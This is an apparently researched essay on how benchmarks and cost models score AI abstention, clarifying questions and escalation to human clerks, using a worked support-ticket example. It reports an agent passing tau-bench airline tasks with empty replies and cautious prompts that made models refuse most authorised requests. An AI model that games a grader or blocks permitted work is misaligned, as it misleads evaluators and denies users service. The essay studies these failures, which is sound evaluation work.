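Small models may not behave like the ones companies buy. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school arithmetic, medical exam questions and hard science questions. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which was 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked them to maximise their score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets zero.

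Other studies found larger changes in behaviour. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models the points for right, wrong and refused answers, with penalties for wrong answers of up to eight times the reward for right ones. According to Moon's summary, leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but their choices still did not maximise their score. They chose better when the prompt split the work into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score, which fits the gains DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju saw from reasoning. Moon also reports that the four commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* article abstained more at higher thresholds. At 0.75 and 0.9, though, all four scored below a system that always abstains.

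In some tests, large models therefore respond to stated payoffs, but too weakly. It is unclear how far this holds for the newest models, because none of these experiments includes the ones that now lead AA-Omniscience.

### Training models on the payoffs

A common form of reinforcement learning uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as most benchmarks. Mohamadi and colleagues changed the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer, and trained a separate model for each penalty. On logic puzzles, a small model trained without a penalty got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained far more often on hard puzzles (60–95%) than on easy ones (5–10%). At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

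The effect was smaller on competition-style mathematics, with a different small model. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75% but raised abstention to 34%. Based on the published rates, the model trained with the penalty of 10 lost roughly three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only twice as much.

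Training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states is harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, but the trained model refused about as often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

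Suppose that half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. In both cases the right answers end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1. More generally, if a share ρ of the answers is right and the rest are wrong, the two values are

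√((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The model can learn from the size of the penalty only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare. In other groups, the penalty drops out of the calculation.

He and colleagues removed the division. In the example, the values become ±1 for a penalty of 1 and ±5 for a penalty of 9. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best decision unchanged. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the threshold, but 81% is well short of the 90% stated in the prompt.

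Learned caution can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, both trained versions went back to answering about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. A company could undo such training by accident with an instruction about style.

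### From a leaderboard to a released model

The studies broadly agree that telling a model the payoff rarely makes it maximise its score, and that training it on payoffs can change when it abstains. None of them tests whether a change in leaderboard scoring has altered a released model.

Mohamadi and colleagues show how the scoring rule could change how systems behave. They scored each of their puzzle models under every penalty. The model trained without a penalty did best when errors carried no penalty, scoring 0.837 per puzzle. At a penalty of 20, it scored −2.36, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559. A developer who released whichever version scored best would therefore release a different model under each rule. It is uncertain whether developers would choose this way while most of the tests they report still reward guessing.

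AA-Omniscience deducts points for errors, but its scores can't show whether this rule changes how models behave, because changes in how often models guess could have causes unrelated to the benchmark. A developer could get better evidence by training the same model twice and counting a penalised score in the choice of final version for only one of the two runs.

A new scoring rule can also change what customers experience without changing any model. Implicit thresholds range from about 53% to over 100%, so a company may buy a more cautious model if it compares models by a penalised score instead of by accuracy. The company may also choose a stricter setting for its own screening step, such as B instead of A in the ticket example.

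## Whether an escalation was warranted

Escalating more often helps a company only if the system escalates the right tickets. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for an escalation, the same as for a correct reply. On the 1,000 tickets, setting A would score 800, B 965 and C 996, and a system that escalated everything would score 1,000. A system would earn as much for passing a password reset to a clerk as for resolving it, with no risk of an error.

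A smaller credit for each escalation reduces the problem. At half a point per escalation, a system scores lower if it escalates tickets it would usually get right. But a model that gets only 40% of password resets right would still score higher by escalating them all. And 300 escalated password resets would earn the same 150 points as 300 escalated billing disputes.

To reward only warranted escalations, the evaluator has to label each ticket as one the system should escalate or one it should handle. The system's decision then falls into one of four cases, depending on the label and whether the system escalated.

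| | Escalation warranted | Escalation not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| System escalates | Warranted escalation | Needless escalation |
| System keeps the ticket | Missed escalation | Right to act, though the reply may still be wrong |

### How to label a ticket

An evaluator can label whether a ticket warranted escalation by checking whether information needed to resolve it was missing. For example, if a customer wants a refund that a shop manager promised by phone, and nobody wrote the promise down, no model can find out what the manager agreed to. If the customer can supply the missing detail, the system should ask her before involving a clerk.

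Missing authority is often easier to label because the evaluator can check the company's policy, for example a $100 limit on the refunds an agent may pay.

When the system has both the information and the authority, the evaluator can compare the expected costs of acting and escalating. At the ticket prices used earlier, an escalation costs $10.50, including the clerk's own errors, and a reply costs $0.20, plus $50 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about a disputed bill. Replying would cost $15.20 on average, so the system should escalate. If the clerk then reaches the same answer as the model, the escalation was still warranted, because the model's answer had a 30% chance of being wrong when the system escalated.

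A grader who labels escalations by checking the withheld replies would therefore reject some warranted escalations and approve some unwarranted ones. She would call 135 of setting B's 300 escalations needless because the model's replies were right. But if the only information available to the system was that 45% of its replies to such tickets are right, all 300 escalations were warranted, because replying would have cost $27.70 per ticket on average. She would also approve 31 of the 300 further escalations at setting C because the model's replies were wrong. Replying to all 300 would have cost only about $5.37 per ticket, so at these prices the system should not have escalated any of them.

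A label based on cost also depends on the system being tested. Escalating the same disputed bill may be warranted for a model with a 70% chance of being right and needless for one with a 95% chance. Benchmark designers can avoid this by leaving out necessary information that any model could get only by asking a person.

### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with such gaps, half of them software repairs and half database questions. Each began as a task that leading models could usually solve, and annotators then added three to five gaps, or "blockers". One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

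The agent usually has to start working before it can notice a gap. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database questions but not explore the databases, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, played by another model, Llama 3.3 70B. That model checks each question against the list of blockers. It supplies the missing detail if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues call the skill being tested "selective escalation", but each request is a clarifying question because the agent keeps the task.

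To support the labels, the designers kept a task only if reference models solved it no more than 5% of the time without the colleague, and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time with all the missing details. They also rejected blockers that an experienced developer could guess, such as a standard port number.

The Ask-F1 score combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

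recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them with five questions, one of which is irrelevant. Its precision and recall are both 80%, so its Ask-F1 is 80%. If it resolves the same four with 50 questions, recall stays at 80% but precision falls to 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

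When given all the details, the four models in the main experiment solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the details, they solved 5–39%. On software repairs, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The table shows database results for six models from the benchmark's longer leaderboard.

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
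|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 54% | 61% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 43% | 63% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33% | 21% | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 69% | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 54% | 23% | 32% |

The scores depend on how well the simulated colleague recognises good questions. To check this, two people labelled agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements. Of the questions the simulated colleague accepted, 97% were relevant, but it rejected 9% of the relevant ones, which lowers an agent's precision and may also lower its recall. It also rejects very broad questions and resolves only one blocker when a question covers two. A real colleague would often be more helpful, so the scores may understate how well these models would do in an office.

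### What equal weights leave out

If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, Ask-F1 can also be written as

2 · resolved / (2 · resolved + irrelevant questions + missed blockers)

One irrelevant question therefore lowers the score as much as one missed blocker. But on a support desk, an irrelevant question might take a minute of someone's time, while a missed blocker might lead to a wrong refund.

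Suppose two agents work on a task with five gaps. The first asks three questions, all relevant, and misses two gaps, for an Ask-F1 of 75%. The second asks 15 questions and resolves all five gaps, for an Ask-F1 of 50%. If a question costs $1 and a missed gap costs $50, the first agent's total cost is $103 and the second's is $15. The second agent asks 12 more questions but misses two fewer gaps, so it is the better choice whenever a missed gap costs more than six times as much as a question.

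The same reversal appears in the benchmark's results. GPT-5.5 had almost twice the Ask-F1 of GLM-5.1 on the database tasks, but GLM-5.1 solved more of them. GLM-5.1 asked many more irrelevant questions for each useful one, but it resolved slightly more blockers. This matters because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. A user who cares mainly about finished work might prefer GLM-5.1, unless her colleagues lose too much time to its questions.

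Trinh and colleagues weighted relevant questions more heavily than irrelevant ones when they trained a model to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a relevant question and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned additional points equal to the share of blockers it had found. On a task with four blockers, finding one is therefore worth 0.55 points, as much as avoiding five and a half irrelevant questions. With these rewards, a 32-billion-parameter model improved on both precision and recall and solved more of the held-out tasks.

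A weighted version of F1 could count missed gaps more heavily, but the evaluator would still have to choose the weight. Publishing the number of questions and missed gaps per task would be more useful, because users could then choose their own weights.

### Testing when an agent should go ahead

Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would stop needlessly when a request is complete. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested agents on both complete requests and requests with one of their three kinds of gap (missing information, an unconfirmed state or missing authority). In a scenario with missing information, a user asks the agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, but the company has two employees called Sarah. In one with an unconfirmed state, the agent restarts a server and has to check that it is running before reporting success. In one with missing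 authority, a user asks for a $5,000 bonus for a named employee but hasn't explicitly confirmed the payment.

The test has 144 scenarios in personnel work and computer operations. In 120 of them the agent should stop or warn the user, and in the other 24 the user has supplied the missing approval, so the agent should go ahead. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven models from four developers under three conditions. The baseline prompt told the agent to be efficient and not to delay. A second prompt advised it to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive actions. In the third condition, software outside the agent also checked each tool call for missing details or missing approval, and then checked whether the action had worked.

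| Model and condition | Stopped or warned when it should | Went ahead when it should |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, baseline | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, cautious prompt | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, software checks | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, baseline | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, cautious prompt | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software checks | 90.0% | 79.2% |

With the software checks, the seven models blocked 87.5–91% of the hazardous actions and completed 75–92% of the authorised ones. With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorised requests, but a test of hazardous requests alone would have made the prompt look like a clear improvement.

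The gain from the software is less certain than it appears in the table. The prompt used with the software also included an instruction to proceed without asking again if the user had already confirmed. The cautious prompt lacked this instruction, and that difference could explain much of the recovery on authorised requests. The results for authorised requests also come from only 24 scenarios. These probably represent just four different situations, because the full set was built from 24 handwritten situations with five paraphrases each.

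The share of stops that are warranted also depends on the mix of requests. GPT-4o with the software checks stopped correctly 108 times and needlessly about twice, so 98% of its stops were warranted. But the test had five hazardous requests for every authorised one. If only 50 of the 1,000 support tickets had such a gap, an agent that stopped at the same rates would make 45 warranted stops and about 79 needless ones, so nearly two-thirds of its stops would be needless.

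### Empty replies and transfers on τ-bench

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks by giving empty replies. This was possible because 19 of the 50 tasks are deliberately impossible, and an unchanged database counts as success on them. An empty reply, a proper refusal and a needless transfer to a human can therefore all earn the same credit on these tasks.

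The empty agent beat a GPT-4o agent's 35%. It would also have beaten some much newer models in Kapoor and colleagues' HAL runs, where GPT-5 scored 30% and o3 scored 20% on 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the database check captures whether the agent understood the task and took the right steps. That is reasonable when the agent has to make a specific change to a booking, but not for these 19 tasks.

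Later versions have fixed part of the problem. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the agent helps a customer repair a phone connection. The grader checks the final state, for example whether the phone has service, and the designers verified that each task starts out unsolved, so an agent that does nothing fails.

Their framework has five possible checks: the database, the final state, the information given to the customer, statements about the conversation, and whether the agent made the expected tool calls. None grades a transfer as an outcome in its own right. The tool-call check can catch a missing transfer if the answer key lists one, but it can't catch an extra transfer because it looks only for listed calls. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) adds a count of missing actions to the original benchmark, but that count can't catch an extra transfer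 either. The database check hasn't changed, so if a task uses only that check, an agent can still earn full credit for transferring a customer whose request it should have refused.

Other revisions correct the tasks themselves. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and the leaderboard also offers a version with only the other 26. Some of the discarded answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed the task.

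*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that excluding the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has since added community corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. An empty reply can still pass even with a correct answer key, so a grader also has to check whether the agent looked up the booking and whether it refused the request or transferred the customer.

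### Whose view of risk the labels reflect

A sceptic can object that a "warranted" label reflects how much risk the benchmark's author is willing to accept. Suppose the support model has a 90% chance of answering a ticket correctly. If an error costs $50, replying costs $5.20 on average and escalating costs $10.50, so escalating is needless. If an error costs $200, replying costs $20.20 and escalating costs $18, so the same escalation is warranted.

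Labels based on authority also involve judgement. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that their labels favour explicit, documented approval, whereas people in some organisations approve things verbally or after the fact. An agent that acts on a manager's usual practice could fail their test and still do what the manager wants.

One remedy is to use several annotators. In HiL-Bench, each task went through five or six rounds of independent human review, which should catch mistakes such as a blocker that the agent could resolve from the files. But reviewers who follow the same guidelines may all share the author's attitude to risk. Publishing each reviewer's label as well as the majority's would help readers distinguish a ticket that three of five people would escalate from one that all five would.

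An evaluator can also write down the escalation policy and label tickets according to it. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses 371 customer-support dialogues and the rule that the agent should escalate when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request counts as raising it again, but a message that adds new information doesn't. Two people who disagree about risk can still agree on whether this rule requires escalation in a given dialogue.

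Even this rule is hard to apply automatically. Each model had to judge whether the agent's last reply followed the rule, escalating if required and not otherwise. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort was right 89% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%. Mazza and Levi also turned the rule into a program that asks a model a series of narrower questions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answering them, the program was right 91% of the time. A benchmark that used one of these as its grader would get about 9% to 22% of its labels wrong.

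A written policy shows its author's view of risk, which others may not share. Three requests may be a sensible limit for a question about opening hours but far too many for a customer who can't access her money. A company can substitute its own limit and relabel the dialogues. It can also redo labels based on cost if the evaluator publishes the prices behind them and each system's estimated chance of being right on each ticket.

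## What an end-to-end evaluation has to price

The full cost of a support desk that uses a model includes the model's fees, the clerks' time and the losses from every wrong result, whether the model or a clerk caused it. The table adds these up for the 1,000 tickets at the prices used earlier: $0.20 for each reply from the model, $50 for each wrong result and $8 for each ticket a clerk handles. Clerks get 5% of their tickets wrong.

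| | A | B | C | Clerks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $200 | $140 | $80 | $0 |
| Model's errors | $10,000 | $1,750 | $200 | $0 |
| Clerks' time | $0 | $2,400 | $4,800 | $8,000 |
| Clerks' errors | $0 | $750 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Total | $10,200 | $5,040 | $6,580 | $10,500 |

B costs less than half as much as using clerks alone. A settles every ticket without help, but its errors cost so much that it saves only $300 compared with clerks alone. Model fees, the only cost shown on most agent leaderboards, are about 3% of B's total.

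The table has no rows for delay or idle staff because the example assumes that clerks start on every ticket immediately and that the company pays them only for the tickets they handle. Few support desks work like that, so a real evaluation needs to account for both delay and idle staff.

### How to measure each item

The provider's bill shows the cost of running the model, including failed attempts and retries. Accuracy scores, risk–coverage curves and penalties for wrong answers all leave this cost out. *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software projects that use agents, counts model fees and human review separately and adds them. In its worked example, model fees are $35.48 of the $152.98 total, or 23%, and the rest is the cost of one hour of review. The inputs are assumptions, and the split between model fees and review can shift by an order of magnitude depending on how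 independently the agents work.

Undetected errors are harder to count because someone has to look for them. Complaints are a poor guide, since a customer who receives a refund by mistake is unlikely to complain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends auditing finished work without telling the auditor whether the worker had AI help. A support desk could mix a random sample of the model's replies with the clerks' replies and have an experienced clerk check them all. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of replies are wrong, the company would have to audit 299 replies and find no errors.

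Plotting completed tasks against running cost sets the harm from these errors to zero, because a wrong reply counts the same as an unfinished ticket. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for security teams, leaves out the harm in another way. If a task takes time τ by hand and the model is right with probability E, the expected staff time is

E·η·τ + (1 − E)·(1 + β)·τ

Here η is the fraction of the usual time that a person still needs when the model is right, including time to write the prompt and check the output. When the model is wrong, the person redoes the whole task, with an overhead β. The formula accounts well for people's time but assumes they notice every error.

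A clerk's time on an escalated ticket includes reading the conversation so far. The cost–accuracy chart, the risk–coverage curve and the usual penalty rule all leave out this time. Ticketing software can record it, as Patwardhan and colleagues' task software did for experts in GDPval. They timed only an expert's first grading of each task, which suits a support desk too, since a clerk usually sees an escalated ticket only once.

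The evaluator also has to measure how long experts take to fix failed drafts. Lijo calculates from GDPval's figures that GPT-5 could make the work between 1.12 times faster, if an expert has to redo every failed draft, and 3.56 times faster, if fixing them takes no time. The published data don't show where in that range the true figure lies.

To measure the effect of delay, the company can log how long customers wait after an escalation and compare how many give up after short and long waits. The comparison is imperfect, because customers with harder problems may also wait longer. A constant price per escalation leaves out the effect of a growing queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) instead uses a fixed cost for each human review and a waiting cost that rises with the number of cases in the queue. In the paper's model, the best policy lets the AI handle riskier cases as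 the queue grows. If the AI becomes less reliable, the best policy escalates more cases, even though the queue gets longer. If demand and unreliability are together too high, no policy can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit.

The clerks' errors need the same blind audit as the model's, and the sample should come from escalated tickets because these may be harder than average. Some evaluations rule out human error by definition. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for example, treat the human's preference as the right answer.

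A reviewer's error rate can also depend on what she believes about the model. Lijo tested this by having one language model review another's briefs on company accounts. The prompt counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, it missed none of them. When the reviewer was told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Skipping the check would have been sensible if the rate had really been 3%, so the false information caused the errors. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but it is a reason to measure clerks' accuracy again after telling them that a new model is more reliable.

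The totals already include the cost of needless escalations, so a separate penalty would count it twice. For example, C's total is $1,540 higher than B's entirely because C escalates 300 tickets that B answers. Scores that count only errors treat the cost of needless escalations as zero. An evaluator can estimate it by having the model draft replies to a sample of the tickets it escalates, without sending them, and checking how many are right.

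### Paying for staff who may not be needed

The price of $8 a ticket works if clerks are paid for each ticket or can switch to other useful work. Most companies pay for shifts. Suppose this company keeps enough clerks to handle all 1,000 tickets in case the model fails. It then pays $8,000 for staff at every setting, and the totals become:

| A | B | C | Clerks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,200 | $10,640 | $9,780 | $10,500 |

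C is now the cheapest because escalating another ticket adds nothing to the payroll. B costs more than having no model, and saves money only if the company can employ fewer clerks or give them other work.

A price per escalation therefore has to reflect how the company employs its staff. Wang and Rachev make a similar criticism of research on learning to defer, which usually charges a constant amount for each question to an expert. When the team is fixed, the price of one more case should depend on how much it delays all the others. That price is close to zero on a quiet day and may be far more than $8 on a busy one.

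Evaluation is a fixed cost. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a firm that spent $7,806 a month on raters to check its agents. The firm received an estimated 428 fewer interview-related tickets a month than it would have at an earlier rate. Nobody had measured what one escalation cost, so the paper tried $25, $50 and $100. At those costs, the raters' pay would be worthwhile if their work caused at least about 73%, 36% or 18% of the reduction, respectively. These figures exclude the time engineers spent fixing what the raters found.

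### The cost–accuracy chart with people included

The same prices can be used to draw a cost–accuracy chart. The horizontal axis should include the cost of the clerks' time, and the vertical axis should count correct results from either the model or a clerk. The horizontal axis should leave out the price of errors, because the vertical axis already reflects them.

| | Model only | Model and clerks |
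|---|---|---|
| A | $200, 80% | $200, 80% |
| B | $140, 66.5% | $2,540, 95% |
| C | $80, 39.6% | $4,880, 96.6% |
| No model | $0, 0% | $8,000, 95% |

C, which was the cheapest and least accurate of the three settings on the first chart, is now the most expensive and most accurate. The point for "no model" has moved from the origin to the far right, and B matches its accuracy for less than a third of the cost.

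A, B and C are still on the frontier. Tossing a coin between A and C for each ticket would cost $2,540 on average, the same as B, but would settle only 88.3% of tickets correctly.

The new chart also shows how escalation differs from abstention. If B abstained on its 300 hardest tickets and nobody picked them up, it would settle 66.5%. At the earlier figure of $30 in lost business per unanswered ticket, B would cost $9,140. Even a desk without a model would be cheaper and more accurate.

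### Changing one assumption at a time

An evaluator rarely knows all these figures well, so she should check which of them could change the result. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does this for errors in American food-assistance payments. It simulates three kinds of review in 27 jurisdictions: ordinary checks of high-risk cases, checks of items flagged by AI, and a combination of the two. The starting assumption is that an ordinary check has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in its category. At 80% or 90%, ordinary checks alone can meet the target in every jurisdiction, but at a median of 2.8 or 2.5 times the cost of the combination, respectively. Changing the time to check a flag from 5 minutes to 2.5 or 10 affects only the cost.

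The clerks' accuracy likewise affects both axes of the ticket chart. If they get 20% of escalated tickets wrong instead of 5%, B's total cost rises to $7,290 and C's to $11,080, which makes C more expensive than A. C also becomes less accurate than B, with 876 right results to B's 905.

Delay adds less to B's total than to C's because B escalates fewer tickets. If each escalation beyond the first 200 costs $5 in delay, B's total rises from $5,040 to $5,540 and C's from $6,580 to $8,580, while A's stays at $10,200. B is the cheapest setting in both tests, though its lead over A is much smaller when clerks make more mistakes.

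The next table shows how far each assumption can move, with the others fixed, before another option becomes cheaper than B.

| Assumption | Value used | B is cheapest between |
|---|---|---|
| Price of error | $50 | $15.60 and $146.25 |
| Clerk's time per ticket | $8 | $2.87 and $25.20 |
| Clerks' error rate on escalated tickets | 5% | 0% and 39.4% |
| Delay per escalation beyond 200 | $0 | $0 and $51.60 |
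| Model fee per reply | $0.20 | $0 and $5.33 |

The model's fee could rise more than 26-fold without changing the choice, so an evaluator with limited time would learn more from estimating the cost of an error than from refining the estimate of the fee.

Varying one assumption at a time can still miss a reversal. The table's ranges include a cost of $20 for an error and $12 for a clerk's time, and B would be cheapest if only one of those changes were made. With both changes, A costs $4,200 and B costs $4,740. Zhang and colleagues address this in their study of power-line photographs by varying the share of defects and the cost of review together.

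The ranges should also extend beyond what anyone has observed. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses escalation rates of 1% to 3%, based on records of agents at work. It then adds a pessimistic case to test whether a large team of agents would still make sense if the other estimates were too optimistic. In this case, which no data support, agents are as weak as the least capable group and cost ten times as much as the most capable. The paper also assumes that weaker agents escalate more often. That may be wrong, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's size didn't predict how cautious it was. Another useful case would be a weak agent that rarely escalates.

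### Whether one price can serve everyone

At the stated clerk costs and model fees, A is best for a company that loses less than $15.60 per error, B for one that loses between $15.60 and $146.25, and C for one that loses more. A games shop and a pharmacy could easily fall on opposite sides of B's range, in which case any single price of error would give the wrong choice for at least one of them.

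The burden of escalation can matter just as much. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studies systems that grant, deny or escalate requests to open protected records. One model that acted only when its confidence was at least 0.95 denied 0.005% of legitimate requests but escalated 75.7% of them. A report of wrongful denials alone would make this model look almost perfect.

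Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati combine the two rates in a cost:

C(λ) = share of legitimate requests denied + λ · share of legitimate requests escalated

λ is the price of escalating a legitimate request when wrongly denying one costs 1. They set no price on wrongful grants, and instead considered only systems that granted at most 2% of the requests they should not have granted. The preferred system changed five times as λ rose.

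| Price of an escalation (λ) | Preferred system |
|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | Model with a confidence threshold of 0.95 |
| 0.002 to 0.028 | Threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.028 to 0.101 | Threshold of 0.8 |
| 0.101 to 0.167 | Threshold of 0.7 |
| 0.167 to 0.214 | Threshold of 0.6 |
| Above 0.214 | Rules and a model combined, with a fixed list of forbidden requests |

The last system escalated none of the legitimate requests but denied 7.7% of them. If a wrongful denial costs $50 and an escalation costs $10.50, as in the ticket example, λ is 0.21 and the threshold of 0.6 is cheapest. At $10.71 per escalation, the last system would become the cheapest. The two would cost almost the same at that point, so choosing the wrong one would add little cost. A larger error in the estimated cost of an escalation would be much more expensive. At a λ of 1, the cautious model with the 0.95 threshold costs almost ten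 times as much as the last system.

The researchers wrote this test's 15-rule policy themselves, and nobody measured what its escalations cost, so the exact boundaries won't apply to a real organisation. But a similar problem arose with two policies derived from real organisations. On one, which covers access to documents, an unchecked list of forbidden requests cut wrongful grants from 30% to 8% but also withheld 54% of the access the policy allowed. Nobody could say whether the list was an improvement without weighting both kinds of error.

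*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) shows how a user can find the best confidence threshold for the penalty she assigns to abstaining. Khan and Misri tested Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options, such as categories of support ticket, and gives a probability for each. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, an abstention has a penalty of c and a right answer has none. Their code takes items with known answers and tries each confidence value as the threshold, along with a setting that abstains on everything. It returns the threshold with the lowest average penalty. They repeated this for a range of values of c, always choosing the threshold on four-fifths of the items and testing it on the rest.

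Laya answered 30.6% of the 1,065 items wrongly. If each wrong answer adds a loss of 1 and each abstention adds c, answering everything gives an average loss of 0.306 per item, and abstaining on everything gives c. When c was 0.1, using a single threshold on Laya's stated confidence gave an average loss of 0.103, slightly worse than handing every item to a person. Laya's stated confidence was too high on questions with 11 or more options, where it averaged 94.7% but only 72.2% of the answers were right. It was slightly too low on questions with three to five options.

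Correcting the confidence separately for each type of question cut the cost from 0.103 to 0.090. The largest saving was 0.028 per item, when c was 0.15. Setting a separate threshold for each type saved about as much without correcting the confidence. A language model wrote and labelled all the items, and the correction worked less well when Khan and Misri tested it on a whole set they had held back. A support desk should therefore run the code on its own tickets. It can work out c from the itemised account, which gives about 0.21 at the ticket prices.

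### A default price or a range

Benchmark designers could publish one default set of prices for errors and clerks' time to give readers a single ranking. The best argument for this is that readers want a headline figure and, without prices, will probably use accuracy or the number of completed tasks. Those figures set both prices to zero, and a rough default may be closer to the truth.

A default penalty can also suit many users if nearby values produce a similar ranking. In UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues deduct 2 points for refusing a question the model should have answered, then recalculate the ranking of 20 models with penalties from 0 to 64. The ranking hardly changes between 0.5 and 4, but larger changes start at 8 and become substantial from 16. The cautious Gemini 3.5 Flash is near the top when the penalty is zero and falls as it increases, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which answers more often,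 rises.

That default of 2 equals the median penalty for an error in UtilityBench. On about half of the questions, a needless refusal is therefore penalized at least as heavily as a wrong answer, so if such a question is certain to have an answer, the model should guess, however likely it is to be wrong. This might suit a service where every refusal creates expensive work, but few users would notice the assumption from the ranking.

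The penalties for errors in UtilityBench are also debatable. Language models read questions in groups of four and picked the one in each group where a mistake would matter most and the one where it would matter least. Lei and colleagues converted these choices into a penalty for each question. On 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one based on 25 people's choices. This is fair evidence about which mistakes are worse, but weaker evidence about how much worse they are. The penalty is 14.56 for recommending a treatment for hand tremors without enough information and 0.91 for guessing an organism's body symmetry. That makes the first mistake 16 times worse than the second, but a hospital might think it is thousands of times worse.

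Lijo rejects default prices for errors because the right price depends on the use. For example, a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. He instead reports a break-even price, which is the time a tool saves per task divided by the extra errors it lets through per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors in every 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. In an experiment with consultants on a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly, the break-even price was only about 48 minutes.

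On the tickets, A saves $7,800 in running costs compared with clerks alone but makes 150 more errors, so it breaks even at $52 per error. That is barely above the $50 used here, so A's $300 advantage is unreliable for a company unsure of its prices. B is better than clerks alone whatever an error costs, because it makes no more errors than they do and costs less to run. Publishing the counts and costs separately shows which comparisons depend on a disputed price.

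Whoever sets the default also has some control over which system wins. A company selling a system that behaves like A could choose an error price of $10, and a rival whose system behaves like C could choose $200. Each could defend its choice by pointing to a real customer.

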